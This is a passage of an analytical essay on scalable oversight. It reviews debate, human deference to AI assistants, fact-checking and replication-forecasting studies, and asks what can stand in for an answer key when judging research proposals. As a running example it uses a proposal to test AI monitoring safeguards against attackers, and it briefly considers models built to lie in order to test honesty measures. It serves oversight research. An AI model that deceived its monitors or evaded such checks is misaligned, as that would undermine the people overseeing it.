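Almost all of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant loss when they cut debates from three rounds to one. So a lab that wants to help its reviewers could start with one independent critique, which takes far fewer resources than a full debate.

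Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had the advisers cooperate. They used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. The models looked for the source of their disagreement, and after each exchange either could switch to the other's answer. Weak AI judges then reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 49.2% after a conventional debate, 57.0% after reading two independent sets of arguments and 19.6% alone.

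This is a large improvement on debate, but the judges contributed little to it. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and in the cases analysed, GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers, including nearly all the wrong ones. Taking the answer of the better adviser in each pair, without discussion or a judge, would have given 64.6%. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers are honest, which is often what oversight is meant to establish. Their procedure is better seen as a way for strong models to correct each other than as a way for a weaker judge to supervise them.

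### Hidden facts and missing skill in research

A reviewer usually has the whole text of a research paper, which makes the job resemble the tasks on which debate helped least. But the paper contains only a selection from a much larger body of material. Its authors may have run experiments they did not report, and the reviewer seldom sees the raw logs or the data. A non-expert reviewer also won't know most of the earlier literature, which anyone can search but nobody can read in full.

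Suppose a paper reports that a new training method beats an old one, but only the logs show that the researchers tried sixty settings for the new method and five for the old. A reviewer who sees the relevant lines needs only modest skill to understand that the comparison may be unfair. An adviser with access to the logs could quote those lines, and software could confirm the quotation. An opposing adviser might then cite an earlier study in which other researchers had already found good settings for the old method. The positive results from debates about stories hidden from the judge apply most directly to disputes like this.

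Research still differs from QuALITY in important ways. A log, unlike a story, may be incomplete, and matching quotations against it cannot reveal a run that nobody recorded. Both advisers also need access to the same files, and research can involve far more material than a story of a few thousand words. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work for scientific questions that require quoting from the published literature. It might work better for refuting the claim that nobody has run an experiment before than for proving it, because a single quotation can refute that claim but no quotation can prove it.

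The results of Kenton and colleagues suggest that giving the reviewer the log is a simpler remedy than debate when the log is short enough to read.

Other parts of the job call mainly for skill. The proposal about testing AI safeguards, for example, describes its whole design, and no hidden passage will settle whether comparing attackers who know different amounts is a sound test. The experiments with critics give some reason to hope that debate can help when an objection leads to something the reviewer can check. If a critic says that two attackers differ in their computing budget as well as in what they know, the reviewer can look at the budgets. But Elasky and colleagues relied on every problem having a known solution to establish that their successful critics were better than the judges. They say that they would eventually like to evaluate research ideas and experimental design, but that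 their experiments do not show the method would work there.

The positive results provide the least evidence that debate helps judges decide whether a finding matters or what follows from it. Even among reading-comprehension questions chosen for their clear answers, Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates judges got wrong, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. For the safeguards proposal, the evidence best supports using debate to find out whether somebody has already run the experiment, with much less support for using it to decide whether the result would change how anyone builds safeguards.

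## Whether the judges evaluated, checked or deferred

The second premise is that assisted people did well because they evaluated what the assistant told them. Their total scores are not enough to confirm this, because an assisted judge can reach a correct answer in four ways. Judges may already know the answer, or they may defer to the assistant when they don't. They may check its claims against a source, such as the text of a story. They may also question it until it contradicts itself, and then trust it less or work out which of its claims are true. Judges who only use what they already know and otherwise defer will repeat every mistake the assistant makes about things they don't know.

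### How far deference alone can go

The following calculation is an illustration, not a finding of Bowman and colleagues. Suppose people know the answers to a share k of four-option questions and guess at random on the rest. Their unaided accuracy h is then

h = k + (1 − k)/4

Now give them an assistant that is right with probability m. If they keep the answers they know and copy the assistant's on all other questions, the team's accuracy is

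k + (1 − k)m

On MMLU, unaided people scored 57.2%, as did the model when it had to answer immediately with a letter. If each party knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, k is about 43% and the team's predicted accuracy is 75.6%. Assisted people in the trial scored 75.4%. So two parties that are each right 57% of the time can reach 76% together without either evaluating anything.

On QuALITY, unaided people scored 48.6% and the model 59.2%. The same calculation predicts 72.0%, while assisted people scored 76.8%.

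Both predictions assume that the model is as accurate on questions people don't know as on questions they do. This probably overstates how much deference would help, since some questions are easy for both people and the model. If the model were right on 70% of the MMLU questions that people knew, its 57.2% average would mean it was right on only 48% of the others. Copying its answers to those others would then bring the team to 70%, and something else would have to explain the remaining five points.

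The predictions also assume that a chat extracts no more from the model than a direct question does, which probably underestimates how well deferring would work. With the model's best MMLU score, 65.6%, the prediction rises to 80.4%, above what people achieved. The two assumptions err in opposite directions, so the close match on MMLU is partly luck. The match shows that deference could explain the whole result, but doesn't prove that it did.

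The extra five points on QuALITY are consistent with people checking the assistant's answers against the story. They looked up its quotations and searched for distinctive words from its paraphrases, such as "radium gun". They seldom cross-examined the assistant, and on average restarted the conversation only once every ten questions, compared with twice per question on MMLU. But checking may not explain the extra points. If the model was as accurate in conversation as in its best QuALITY result, 66.9%, deference alone would predict a score of 77.3%. With only 100 questions, a five-point difference could also be chance. The descriptions of how people worked are therefore better evidence of checking than the score is.

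Under this formula, the team's advantage over the model alone is k(1 − m), which shrinks as models improve. The advantage is 18 points on MMLU, but it would fall to 2 points if the model were right 95% of the time and people knew just as much as before. A judge who knows none of the answers adds nothing to any model in this way.

### Longer conversations and wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of deference in the transcripts of the 2022 trial. On MMLU, people who answered correctly had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who answered incorrectly. In a second set of data from the same experimenters, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who had restarted the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. On QuALITY, the number of messages made no difference.

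In the version of their paper presented at AAAI 2026, Recchia and colleagues conclude that people probably answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred. With this strategy, shorter conversations would more often end in right answers. But differences in question difficulty alone would produce a similar pattern, because people talk longer about hard questions and still get more of them wrong. Cross-examination might have helped on those hard questions. To find out, an experimenter would have to randomly assign who may cross-examine the assistant.

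Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge could help little. They recruited 192 online workers and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The assistant was GPT-3.5, and they chose the questions so that its direct answers were right on exactly three of each person's four. People gave a first answer, chatted with the assistant for as long as they liked and answered again, without using the web. The instructions included the questioning techniques that had seemed to work in the 2022 trial.

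Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still short of the model's 75%. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, statistically indistinguishable from the model's score, while the others scored 69%, clearly below it. Reading both sides also made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating, but Kenton and colleagues saw the same effect when AI judges heard an opponent as well as an adviser.

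Each person faced one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 (38%) got it right, fewer than expected from tossing a coin. In 20 of the 72 cases, the assistant happened to support the right answer during the chat, so deferring to it would also have worked. In another 40, people got the assistant to contradict itself, put together the right answer from what it said under questioning, or both. Questioning therefore corrected about a fifth of the model's errors. Most of the remaining 12 were accidents or lucky guesses.

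One participant's long exchanges worked so well that GPT-3.5, told to imitate them, scored 84.9% on similar questions. Recchia and colleagues think the technique mainly gave the model more chances to reason and correct itself. Newer models already reason at length before they answer, so a judge may gain much less by prompting them to do so, and a model that deceives competently might not contradict itself.

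### Twenty minutes of research

The workers in that experiment had nothing to check the assistant against. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban translation. For each question, the freelancers gave a probability for each option, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI tools. For half of the freelancers, GPT-4 also wrote a list of things to look up to test its answer. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, the list included the two verbs that distinguished the options.

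People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so after about 16 hours of research per person, neither group did better than if they had copied GPT-4's answers. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer scored 73%, and the best two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in those two groups. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers lowered scores, but their results give no sign that it helped.

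More worryingly, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong, and a bonus of $15 for every right answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and someone who looks these up and confirms them can end up trusting the conclusion without having tested it.

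GPT-4's poor suggestions may be part of the reason, since experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about better guidance, but it does show that access to sources is not enough. A reader of a QuALITY story has one text that contains the answer, whereas the freelancers had to find the relevant rule of evidence or surgical practice, recognise it and apply it to the case. Their task is much closer to what a non-expert has to do when checking a research paper against the literature.

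### Evidence without a verdict

Fact-checking has given better results. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, researchers at Google DeepMind had people and an AI system judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The system searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. When the researchers let a vote of several people decide the 280 sentences on which the system was least confident, combined accuracy rose to 89.3%.

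They also tried nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences. The only one that clearly improved accuracy showed people the search results and quotations without the system's reasoning or verdict. When the system's verdict was right, this help raised accuracy from 71% to 79%. When it was wrong, people did about as well as they had unaided (64% against 62%). Adding the reasoning and verdicts brought accuracy to 86% when the system was right but made people do worse than unaided when it was wrong, and the gain and loss roughly cancelled out.

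With the quotations, combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice may explain some of that, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided people had improved so much that combined accuracy reached 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer made a difference, and showing people the full output with verdicts and confidence levels lowered their accuracy. A laboratory that uses assisted judging would have to keep testing whether the assistance still helps.

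Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, got a similar result with material closer to research. Their participants checked details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from conservation science articles, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% of the details were wrong. One was an invented 35% rise in a bird's breeding success, whereas the article had reported that feeding predators cut the bird's nest losses from 53% to 22%. People given the three most relevant paragraphs judged about as accurately as people given the whole article, and were faster. People given an AI-written explanation missed more errors. The model that wrote the explanations was instructed to justify each detail, which made this a hard test, but an assistant that shares the author's mistake will justify it even without such instructions.

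Sources can mislead people as well. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors dermatology questions, first without help and then with an AI answer and its citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the AI's answer in the citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a citation supported it. The numbers are small, and doctors whom the answer had already persuaded may have been readier to see support in its citations. Still, trained people reading real sources in their own field gave up correct answers because a source seemed to favour a wrong one.

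### A wider range of tasks

The success in fact-checking does not extend easily to other work. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, compared with 49.9% for a vote of several people. Sending selected questions to people raised the model's score by only 0.4 points, which the study could not distinguish from chance. There was little to gain because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The model's confidence also gave little indication of which questions those were.

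The researchers showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People improved mostly by adopting good suggestions, and did not become clearly better at rejecting bad ones.

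Xu and colleagues also had the model split questions into parts and pass the uncertain parts to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on a small set of QuALITY questions but fell by 42 points on GPQA, and the method failed completely at detecting deception. The model had split up the subject of each conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Reviewing a paper piece by piece carries the same risk, because reviewers may approve every citation and calculation without anyone checking whether the experiment answers the paper's question.

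*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Compared with the better of the two, the combination did 0.46 better when people were stronger and 0.54 worse when the AI was.

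One study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design for three tasks. Two of them were classifying pictures of birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On the reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If that is right, non-experts are poorly equipped to supervise a model that is better at research than they are.

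Most of these experiments predate current assistants, and the losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options. Vaccaro and colleagues found no reliable average effect from showing people explanations or confidence levels. An explanation that helps when the AI is right and misleads when it is wrong will often have an average effect near zero, so this finding need not contradict the fact-checking results.

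Judges can also reach a judgment without seeing the AI's answer, which prevents them from deferring to it. A study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, found that combining separate diagnoses by medical professionals and AI models gave better results than either group alone, because the two made different mistakes. This approach requires people whose judgments are accurate enough to improve the combined result, and those of the non-experts in a sandwiching experiment may not be.

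### Learning when to distrust the assistant

Participants in the 2022 trial got feedback that people rating research usually lack. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who received feedback adjusted how much they relied on a model's advice. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded people as often as one that had been right four times in a row. It changed their minds 89% of the time when they started out unsure and 44% of the time when they started out confident.

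Money and feedback made people more likely to reject a chatbot's wrong advice, but they still accepted most of it. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes experiments by Shaw and Nave in which a chatbot secretly gave either right or confidently wrong answers to reasoning problems. People who consulted it scored 25 points above the unaided group when it was right and 15 points below when it was wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in a later experiment, a small bonus and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%.

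How an answer is displayed can also affect whether people check it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people shown an ordinary chat answer checked it no more often when it was wrong than when it was right. When the interface also showed how uncertain the model was about its answer as a whole, 51% reported searching the web when the answer was wrong and 40% when it was right. This modest improvement depends on the model being less certain when it is wrong.

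### What a judge of research could use

A non-expert judging a research proposal knows little about the field, although someone from a neighbouring field may know enough statistics to spot a bad comparison. A judge can defer to the assistant on research as easily as on anything else, but the ratings are then the assistant's, and a laboratory could collect them without paying a person. If the assistant is a copy of the model that wrote the proposal, a judge who defers lets the model approve its own work.

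Checking against a source is the most promising of the four. It suits questions about research that a record can settle, such as whether a cited paper reports the number attributed to it or whether the code computes the stated metric. The experiments suggest that judges should see the relevant passage without the assistant's opinion of it, and should look for evidence against the conclusion as well as for it. Like debate, checking against a source helps less when the judge has to assess a design.

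A judge could check for contradictions with little effort by asking the assistant for the proposal's main flaw in several fresh conversations and comparing the answers. If the answers disagree, the judge learns not to rely on any single one, but not which is correct. This check is harder to interpret for research than for exam questions, because inconsistent answers may reflect a real dispute among experts.

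### Accuracy where the assistant is wrong

Overall accuracy hides deference because a good assistant is right most of the time. Splitting it in two reveals the difference:

overall accuracy = m × a + (1 − m) × b

Here a is the judge's accuracy on items where the assistant is right, and b is the accuracy where it is wrong. A judge who always defers has an a of 100% and a b of zero. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, a was about 82% and b was 38%, which gives the overall 71%. Experimenters need both numbers, since a judge who rejected everything would do perfectly on the assistant's errors in a two-option test. They also need unaided scores on the same items, to see whether the assistant made things better or worse. Three of the experiments allow that comparison:

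| Experiment | Help given | Change where the AI was right | Change where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human-AI Complementarity* | Search results and quotations | +8 points | +2.5 points (could be chance) |
| Xu and colleagues | Two likeliest answers, with explanations | +17 points | +5 points (could be chance) |
| Shaw and Nave, as described by Wharton Executive Education | Chatbot | +25 points | −15 points |

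None of the three shows a clear improvement in cases where the AI was wrong, which are the cases that need oversight. The evidence for the second premise is therefore weak. People can catch some of an assistant's errors, especially when they have a text to check or can read both sides of an argument, but most of their measured gains come from accepting answers that were already right.

The test requires more questions as assistants improve. An assistant that is right 75% of the time makes 12 errors in 48 questions, while one that is right 96% of the time makes about two. To collect 100 errors from the second assistant, an experimenter needs 2,500 questions. Planting errors, as Irons and colleagues did, reduces the number of questions needed, but planted errors may be easier to spot than those a model makes on its own. With either method, somebody has to know which of the assistant's judgments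 are wrong.

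## What an answer key does, and what can replace it for research

In a question-answering experiment, the answer key shows which of the assistant's judgments are wrong. A research proposal has no answer key, so the third premise, that research has a standard that can fill the role of expert accuracy, depends on finding a substitute. An answer key serves several purposes, and each possible substitute serves only some of them.

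### The jobs of an answer key

The most obvious use of an answer key is to score the judges. Bowman and colleagues could mark 100 answers per person with almost no effort, and every accuracy in the formula for the gap closed is a rate of agreement with some key. If a non-expert gives the proposal about attackers and safeguards a 4 and an expert gives it a 2, neither person has an accuracy until somebody specifies what the scores were supposed to measure.

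A key also comes with a short list of options. A judge with four options scores 25% by guessing and can do better by ruling out the implausible ones. In debate, each side argues for one of two candidate answers. Someone reading the safeguards proposal has no such list, so they have to think of possible objections as well as assess them, and several may matter or none. Asking which of two proposals is better restores a pair of options, but both proposals may be bad.

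Making an answer key forces test-makers to find out which questions have clear answers. Pang and colleagues had screened the QuALITY questions, so a wrong answer was probably the judge's mistake rather than a flaw in the question. When two people disagree about a research proposal, the question may have no settled answer.

A key also lets people learn which ways of questioning the assistant work. Participants in the 2022 trial seem to have learned little from this feedback, but experimenters need it to choose between oversight methods. Without a key, a laboratory could have its judges ask the assistant for a list of weaknesses or for arguments on both sides, and never learn which produced better ratings.

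Finally, researchers can use a key to detect misplaced trust, such as trust in the group vote's confident errors on MMLU. Without a key, a laboratory would see the confidence but not the errors.

### Five substitutes applied to one proposal

Suppose a laboratory is choosing between the safeguards proposal and a simpler rival, which would give the monitoring system new instructions and count how many attacks it catches on a public test. Experts prefer the safeguards proposal because its result could change what the laboratory keeps secret. The laboratory runs both and finds that the extra information makes no difference to the attackers, while the new instructions raise the share of attacks caught from 70% to 78%. Another team then repeats both experiments with a different monitoring model. The extra information again makes no difference, but the new instructions no longer improve the catch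 rate. Many later papers still build on the instructions because they are easy to copy, and few build on the study of attackers.

The case is invented, but nothing in it is unusual. The two proposals change places depending on the standard:

| Standard | What it measures | What it misses | Which proposal comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the experiment | Whether the method worked, and by how much | Whether the result matters; the value of finding no effect | New instructions |
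| Replication | Whether the finding recurs in new data | Whether the question was worth asking | Safeguards |
| Planted flaw | Whether a judge notices a known defect | The merit of the original proposal | Neither |
| Later influence | How much later work takes up the idea | Whether the idea was right | New instructions |
| Expert verdict beforehand | Overall merit, including importance | Mistakes that the experts share | Safeguards |

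A judge who preferred the safeguards proposal would be right by two of these standards and wrong by two others.

### Running the experiment

An experiment's result is the closest thing to an answer key because it doesn't depend on what anyone thought of the proposal, though it could still depend on who ran the experiment. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, checked this by having two AI models carry out the same 66 ideas for improving or worsening machine-learning programs. The scores were nearly the same on 58 of them. Some of the exceptions were open-ended ideas that left choices, such as which extra data to use, to whoever carried them out. The safeguards proposal leaves many such choices, including the coding task and the number of transcripts, so two teams could follow it faithfully and get different answers.

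Results can also show who is right when a model is better than the experts, which expert opinion cannot do. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), people and AI models designed series of experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best experts' scores with less than half the computing time on average, though the uncertainty is wide (the experts needed between 1.15 and 4.37 times as much). Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose eight tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results, but few proposals in AI safety come with a single score to improve.

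The main obstacle is the time it takes to carry out research ideas. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one idea about prompting language models. This took about 4,400 hours in total, even though each idea was small enough to finish within three months. A laboratory can carry out only a fraction of its proposals, and if it chooses only those its judges approve, it won't learn which of the rejected ones were good.

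### Ratings before and after the work

Si and colleagues tested whether research ideas that looked good as proposals would still look good after someone had carried them out. Language-model researchers had already rated the ideas, 24 from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. Forty-three researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper on it. A new panel of 58 reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

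| Average score out of 10 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost their lead and finished slightly behind. With so few projects, that final gap could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' larger drop in ratings is very unlikely to be. Across individual ideas, the ratings before and after were mostly only weakly related. An assisted non-expert who had matched the first panel perfectly would have scored full marks for "expert accuracy" while overrating the AI ideas by almost two points.

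The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before the ideas were carried out, reviewers tended to assume that a method would succeed and ask how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable metrics and heavy computing requirements. One reviewer had been impressed that an AI idea called for native speakers to rate a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer called this a weakness. Six AI ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Similarly, a team short of time would be tempted to drop the live version of the test in the safeguards proposal.

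The later scores are still expert opinions, though better informed ones. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used measured results instead. They took pairs of methods from published papers and asked which one had won on most of the benchmarks. Twenty-five language-model researchers judged 45 difficult pairs, five people to a pair. Their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Using only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raised accuracy to 60.0%. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on earlier results, with access to literature search, scored 64.4%. With 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be from about a third to nearly two thirds.

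This is a problem for sandwiching because if experts score 49% and non-experts would score about 50% by guessing, there is no gap for assistance to close. A measured result can provide the accuracy that the third premise requires, but it may also show that experts have no advantage over non-experts on this question. The experts' level of agreement did not reveal the problem. Individuals matched their panel's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if panels of five decided by tossing coins.

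Models have become better at such predictions. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model that picked the better of two ideas 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for GPT-5. Their pairs come from public leaderboards, so the two ideas can come from different papers. Wen and colleagues avoided comparing ideas across papers because one team may have tuned its method more carefully or prepared its data differently, and the answer key would then partly reflect the team's effort. Bansal and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time. It was much worse at predicting the size of the effect, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in results. They did not test people on the same ideas, so we can't tell from the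 82% figure whether an assisted non-expert would do better or worse than the model.

Experts may still have some sense of which results they can predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) collected predictions from experts and models of 405 recent results in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts were right about 20% of the time and models between 14% and 26%. But experts were right about 80% of the time on the results they considered most predictable and about 5% on those they considered least predictable, whereas the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated a result. A judge could not use such ratings to decide which of an assistant's forecasts to rely on. Discovering this required an answer key, which cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert work.

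### Forecasting which findings replicate

Replication means testing a claim again with new data. Large projects have repeated hundreds of social-science studies, so researchers can ask people to forecast the outcomes and then score the forecasts. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) asked 233 people without a psychology PhD to predict whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. People given only a short description of each study were right 59% of the time. Those who also learned how strong the original evidence was, with an explanation in words, were right 67% of the time.

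Experts had written those descriptions for lay readers. In *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022) instead gave 405 online workers the original abstracts and methods from 89 psychology papers. The workers read carefully, and 92% of their responses gave the correct number of participants. Their average forecast favoured replication for all 89 findings, but only 36 replicated, an accuracy of 40%. The findings they rated most likely to replicate did so no more often than the others. The two experiments used different findings and questions, so the descriptions may not account for the whole difference in results. Neither experiment included an AI assistant, but one could write descriptions for lay readers, which would be a good test of assisted judging.

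The repliCATS project has people estimate a claim's chance of replicating, discuss it in a group and estimate again. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) used this procedure to compare beginners, nearly all undergraduates, with people more experienced in evaluating social science. On 29 claims that other researchers then tested, the beginners' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 69% of cases, and the more experienced group's were in 61%.

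The beginners' result is not clearly a success, because 19 of the 29 claims replicated and answering "yes" every time would have scored 66%. Neither group's forecasts had a statistically reliable correlation with the outcomes. A simple forecast based on the original study's p-value, a standard measure of how strongly data count against there being no effect, got 76% right. The experienced group were not specialists in the topics either, so the comparison doesn't show how much subject knowledge would help.

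Other forecasts have done better. An earlier repliCATS study, *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, reached 84% on 25 claims. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a later set of 37 claims, repliCATS reached 68% and a project in which people traded bets on the outcomes reached 73%. People can evidently tell something from a paper about whether its finding will hold up. But *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) concludes that repeating a study is much more informative than forecasting the result.

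Automated forecasts, which an assistant might offer a judge, have an uneven record. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports a median accuracy of 51% in the first round of a public competition and 63% in the second. In the third round, which moved to studies of health behaviour, only 8 of 15 teams did better than giving every claim a 50% chance of replicating, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. A judge relying on such a system would need to know how well it performs in the field being judged.

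People can disagree about whether a replication succeeded. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated studies from 164 papers and applied 13 published criteria for success. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75% depending on the criterion, and was 49% by the usual one, a statistically significant result in the same pattern as the original. Suppose the second team in the invented case had found that the new instructions helped by two points instead of eight. With enough trials, the finding would pass the usual criterion, but it could fail one that requires an effect of similar size.

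### Planted flaws, later influence and expert verdicts

Planting a flaw gives the experimenter an answer key immediately. For example, an experimenter can take a sound version of the safeguards proposal, give the best-informed attacker twice the computing budget, and see whether judges notice that the comparison is no longer fair. The paired designs of Ebadian and colleagues apply the same approach to machine-learning experiments. Because the experimenter knows where the defect is, they can score judges with little effort and detect misplaced trust. As with the planted errors in fact-checking, the defects may be unusually easy to spot. Judges also have to avoid faulting sound proposals, and testing this requires proposals known to be sound. It is harder to establish that a proposal is sound than that it has a defect.

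Later influence can be used to score any idea that researchers could have taken up, including ideas with no single measurable result. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models read a field's papers up to a cutoff date and propose up to five ideas, then checked whether later papers pursued them. The older Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1, but they also produced broader ideas, which are presumably easier to match with some later paper. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of the advantage came from breadth. "Study how attackers learn about safeguards" would probably score better than the actual proposal with its three attackers, but it would be much less useful to the person running the study. An idea can also be influential and wrong, as the luminiferous aether was.

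Of the five, only expert verdicts directly address whether a proposal is worth doing, and they are available before anyone spends money on it. For this reason, Baig and colleagues scored AI models against them. But a judge trained or selected to agree with experts also reproduces their mistakes. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes automated systems designed to predict how human experts would assess the replicability of claims. The systems' predictions modestly matched the range of human judgments but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not.

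### Judgments that no later result settles

Answer keys that arrive later exist only for empirical claims that some observation can settle, and many important judgments in AI safety are not of that kind. Running the safeguards experiment would show how often each test attacker succeeds, but not whether those attackers behave like a capable model that was really trying to escape control. Likewise, no score on an honesty test shows whether the test measures honesty or only the ability to recognise a test.

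Bowkis and colleagues explain why waiting does not solve this. Physics has recovered from many bad judgments because later experiments contradicted them. In alignment research, the evidence that a system was wrongly judged safe might not come until it has been deployed and done serious harm, which would be too late to be useful.

The best reply is that partial keys still expose bad judges. If someone overlooks an attacker's doubled computing budget, there is good reason not to trust their opinion on whether the attackers are realistic. The workers who read psychology papers for Wang and colleagues could answer factual questions about them, and only the replication results showed that their forecasts were worthless. Experimenters can also build partial keys for some of the harder judgments. They could train a small model to lie about something they can check, then give it the honesty test.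 If the model passes, everyone who endorsed the test was wrong about at least one case. Bowkis and colleagues would add that someone still has to judge what a result from a model built for the purpose implies about a more powerful one.

The reply gives a stronger reason to reject judges who fail a partial key than to trust those who pass. Passing is weak evidence of skill at a different judgment, and different marks of good research don't reliably go together. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that whether a finding replicates, whether it survives other reasonable analyses and whether the original calculation can be repeated are only weakly related. Rejecting judges can also be a mistake. The experts who could not pick the winning method for Wen and colleagues might still be excellent at spotting an unfair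 comparison, and a laboratory that dismissed them would lose reviewers it needs.

For the safeguards proposal, a laboratory could test whether its judges notice an unequal budget and whether they correctly predict which attacker does best. It would still have to rely on expert opinion about whether the test attackers resemble a real one.

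## What expert accuracy means when experts disagree

When Baig and colleagues had AI safety researchers score short proposals independently, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A non-expert who always agreed with one of them would have disagreed with the other almost half the time.

A judge can agree with an expert without being accurate, because the expert may be wrong. On exam questions, agreement and accuracy are nearly the same, because experts are usually right and experimenters can use an answer key to find their mistakes. For most research proposals, experimenters can measure only agreement, but the third premise is about accuracy. Whether agreement is a guide to accuracy depends partly on why the experts disagree.

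### Misreadings, forecasts and values

Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers discussing their scores and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer text |
| One did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | A literature search |
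| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | An experiment, if one is possible |
| Different weights on importance, practicality and novelty | 21% | A decision about priorities |
| Unclear how far the proposal answers the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | Varies |

The first three causes account for about a third of the disagreements, and an assistant could help with all three. For example, if a researcher marks down the safeguards proposal for handing attackers a batch of transcripts because they missed that it includes a live version of the test, an assistant can point to the sentence describing the live version.

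Forecasts are harder, but they still have a correct answer. If two researchers disagree about whether the transcripts will help an attacker, running the experiment would show which of them was closer. For many questions in AI safety, though, the answer comes late or never.

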